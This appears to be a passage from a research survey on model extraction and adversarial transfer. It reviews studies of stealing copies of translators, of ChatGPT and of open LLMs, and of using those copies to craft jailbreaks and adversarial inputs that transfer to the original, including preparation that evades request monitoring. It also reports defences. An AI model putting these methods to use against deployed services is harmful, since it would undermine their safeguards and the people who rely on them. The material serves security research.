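In the matched pairs here, the victim and the copy have the same architecture and also start from the same public weights. RoBERTa-base helps separate the two effects because it has almost the same layers as BERT-base but different weights. Transfer to it was 11 points lower than to BERT-base. This suggests that a good part of the benefit of matching comes from the weights, but RoBERTa also splits text into tokens differently, which could also explain the gap.

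Tokenization may strongly affect transfer between text models. A word-level model may treat a misspelled word as unknown, while a character-level model receives the same word with one letter changed, and BERT splits it into unfamiliar pieces. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) measured how mismatches in several properties of text classifiers affect transfer, compared with transfer between two models that differ only in their random starting weights. A mismatch in tokenization lowered transfer the most, followed by architecture, embedding type and size, and this order held for every attack and dataset tested. None of those models was a copy of another, but an attacker who knows the victim's tokenizer can easily use the same one.

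### Copies of commercial translators

Wallace, Stern and Song attacked translation systems, which produce sentences instead of labels. They used BLEU to measure how closely a copy's output matched its victim's. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases two translations share, and researchers normally use it to compare a system's output with a human translation.

They first copied German-to-English systems that they had trained themselves. The victim in the first four rows is a transformer.

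| Copy | BLEU against human translations | BLEU against the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture and source sentences | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| Same architecture, different sentences | 33.9 | 67.7 |
| Convolutional, same sentences | 34.2 | 66.2 |
| Convolutional, different sentences | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| Transformer copy of a convolutional victim | 34.2 | 69.7 |

Two transformers trained on the same human translations with different random seeds had an agreement score of 62.1. Even the worst-matched copy agreed slightly more than that with its victim. As with image classifiers, architecture had little effect on quality and somewhat more on agreement. There are no transfer rates for these pairs, so these results don't show whether the convolutional copies would also produce weaker attacks.

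Wallace and colleagues next copied the English-to-German translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million sentences, at an estimated cost of as little as $10, and trained a large transformer on the translations. On news text, the copies scored within 0.6 BLEU of the services. One attack changes a few words of the input so that a chosen word in the translation becomes its opposite. Another turns a sentence into apparent nonsense that still produces the original, offensive translation. The transfer rates count only attacks that worked on the copy.

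| Service | BLEU between copy and service | Transfer, reversed word | Transfer, nonsense input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 65.6 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 67.7 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 69.0 | 23.0% | 11.0% |

The copy of Systran matched its victim most closely, but it had the highest transfer rate for one attack and the lowest for the other. Three services are too few to show a trend, and they may differ in how easy they are to fool.

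The rates are lower than those for image classifiers, but the attacker needs a specific wrong output from a system that could write almost anything. Attacks with a looser goal succeeded much more often. In 76 of 100 tests, a short phrase made Bing leave out both the phrase and whatever followed it.

As a no-query baseline, the team also trained the same kind of transformer on the same 4.5 million English sentences, paired with ordinary German translations instead of Google's. Its attacks transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as the copy's. Since the two models differ only in whose translations they learned from, Google's translations, which were plain text without probabilities, seem to account for the other half of the copy's transfer rate.

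Wallace and colleagues also tested a defence. For each request, the victim model produces 100 alternative translations, discards those that differ from its first choice by more than an adjustable limit, and returns the one that would most misdirect a copy's training.

| Defence | BLEU between copy and victim | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| Strict limit | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| Medium limit | 57.8 | 29.5% |
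| Loose limit | 53.5 | 27.0% |

Agreement and transfer both fall, but at different rates. With the loose limit, the copy agrees with the victim less than two independently trained transformers agree with each other (62.1). Its attacks still transfer 27% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two transformers that the team trained on separate halves of the data. The two baselines come from different pairs of models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a copy can pick up the victim's weaknesses without matching its exact wording.

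### Stealing one skill from a large model

A large language model can do thousands of tasks, and an attacker may want to copy only one. In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's ability to answer questions about a passage. They collected about 83,000 usable answers for $50 and trained RoBERTa-large on most of them. The copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time.

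Their attack adds a misleading sentence to the passage. It fooled the copy 28% of the time and ChatGPT 26% of the time. When Birch and colleagues generated more variants and kept those that worked best on the copy, success rose by 26 points on the copy and 11 points on ChatGPT.

A stolen copy less than a hundredth of ChatGPT's size was of some use for choosing attacks, but it is less clear that training on ChatGPT's answers made it useful. A sentence that confuses one capable model may also confuse another. Birch and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on the correct answers, but they tested on ChatGPT only the examples chosen with the stolen copy, so their results don't show whether the other model would have worked as well.

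*On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (2023) compares copies of OpenAI models' programming skills with existing code models. The copies helped to find up to 9.5% more adversarial examples.

### Does similarity predict jailbreak transfer?

Recent work on large language models is mostly about jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with a request it should refuse. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested about 10,000 known jailbreaks on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

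They measured similarity inside the models, using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly. If N₁ and N₂ are the sets of neighbouring pairs found in two models, then

similarity = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|.

One study measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts whether it works on another. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it varied widely between less similar ones. The relationship between similarity and transfer was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

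A correlation like this could come from shared training data or shared ancestors, so the team also changed the similarity directly. They trained a model from one family on a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, which is model extraction with ordinary queries and plain text answers. In the largest of three experiments, the target was Gemma-2 27B and the copy started as Qwen-2.5 14B. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models shared about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, up from 44.

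After the training, jailbreaks that worked on the copy succeeded more often on the target than before. This held in all three experiments, both for known jailbreaks and for new ones made on the copy. The training included none of the target's answers to harmful requests, so a service that watches only for suspicious requests could miss this kind of preparation.

The experiment shows that training on the target's answers can improve transfer, but it doesn't show that greater similarity to the target is the reason. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, and transfer didn't follow the same curve. When the copy and target came from the same family, training barely changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already similar. A useful control would be to train the same model on a different model's answers to the same instructions.

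A copy trained on a target's ordinary answers won't necessarily refuse what the target refuses. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a Llama-3 8B model trained only on the answers of Meditron, a medical model. On 5,000 harmful prompts, the copy gave unsafe answers more often than either Meditron or the original Llama. This makes it unreliable for testing jailbreaks against Meditron, since a prompt can succeed on the copy without exploiting a weakness Meditron has. Angell and colleagues avoided this problem by also training their copies to keep refusing.

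### Evidence against a simple link

A later study, *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite relationship for models from different families. It compared four measures of internal similarity with how well jailbreaks optimised on one model worked on another. The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. CKA and RSA both compare which prompts each model represents as close together and which as far apart.

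| Similarity measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.91 | −0.34 |
| RSA | 0.74 | −0.69 |
| Variance explained | 0.72 | −0.51 |
| Distance ratio | 0.57 | −0.30 |

An attacker who copies a closed model usually has to start from a different family, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. These correlations don't show that making a copy more similar would reduce transfer, because they compare different models, and some targets are harder to jailbreak than others whatever the source. Angell and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence on this question because they keep the target fixed and change only the copy. The two studies also used different prompts, jailbreaks and measures of success, any of which could explain part of the conflict.

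Wertheizer and colleagues then built a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful prompts away from those of another model. On Mistral-7B, it cut the success rate of transferred jailbreaks from 36% to about 1%. They take this as support for the idea that jailbreaks transfer through shared representations. But the defence also trains the model to refuse, and when they removed the part that reduces similarity, the success rate still fell to zero, so they can't conclude from this defence that lower similarity stops the transfer. That part is useful in practice, because without it the model refused far too many harmless requests.

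In these studies, two models are similar if they relate prompts to each other in similar ways, even if their internal numbers differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested whether this distinction matters by optimising an attack directly on the embeddings that enter a model, without limiting it to real tokens. These attacks failed on other models, even when the embeddings had the same length. Attacks written in text do transfer, because each model converts the text into its own internal form. An attacker with a copy therefore gains nothing from optimising embeddings directly unless the copy's internal form also matches the victim's.

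Whether a jailbreak transfers can depend on how the attacker crafts it as well as on the choice of copy, just as FGSM and I-FGSM gave different results on the same digit classifier. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) separates transfer to another model from transfer to another request on the same model. On Mistral-7B, Wertheizer and colleagues found that text optimised for one harmful request worked on 51% of unrelated ones. Such an attack probably exploits a general weakness in the model, which another model is more likely to share.

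### The same answer for different reasons

In the stop-sign example, two models gave the same labels but relied on different features. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how often something like this happens in large language models. It compares 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on yes-or-no questions about a short passage.

For each question they calculated a model's log-odds,

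ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in ℓ, which they call the sentence's attribution. Two models agree in their predictions if their log-odds rise and fall together across questions, and in their attributions if removing the same sentences has similar effects. They measured both kinds of agreement with r², the share of the variation in one model's values that the other's can explain.

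| What the researchers compare | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.72 |
| Attributions, removing sentences | 0.45 |
| Attributions, removing single words | 0.17 |

Attribution agreement is similar to gradient alignment because both describe how the output responds when the input changes. It is also easier to measure, since it needs only the probabilities of a few tokens. If the results carry over to stolen copies, a copy's agreement with its victim would overstate how well an attacker can tell which words to edit. The typo attack by He and colleagues depends on identifying those words.

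Part of the gap between predictions and attributions arises because the models easily agree on the answer. Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", the scores are 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions, and among those whose answer is "no" they are 0.41 and 0.43. So two models can look alike mainly because both are usually right, as with accurate image classifiers.

Chlenski and colleagues also compared the internal states and attention of the open models. Removing a sentence changed the models' internal states by similar amounts (0.84), but in different directions relative to the answer (0.20). Attention, which governs how much each token draws on the others, was nearly the same across models (0.90), but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another's attributions. An attacker who saw that a copy attends to the same words as the victim would therefore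 learn almost nothing about which words change the victim's answer.

Related models agreed far more closely. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, had agreement scores of 0.96 on predictions and 0.83 on attributions. This is consistent with the attacks on BERT and on robot controllers, which transferred better when the surrogate and the target shared an ancestor.

Some models can still identify which parts of an input matter to an unrelated model. When a single sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. On the other questions, it did so 47% of the time. An attacker could therefore expect a surrogate to be most useful on inputs where one piece of evidence dominates.

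None of these models was a copy of another, and Chlenski and colleagues didn't test any attacks. A stolen copy might score higher on attributions because it learns from the victim's answers. This has become harder to check because the GPT-5 and Claude models don't return token probabilities. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, treat text-only access as the standard case and find that the ranking of extraction methods depends on whether one measures the copy's ability or its fidelity. With text alone, an attacker can still delete a sentence and see whether the victim's answer changes, but learns nothing from the many deletions that only lower the victim's confidence.
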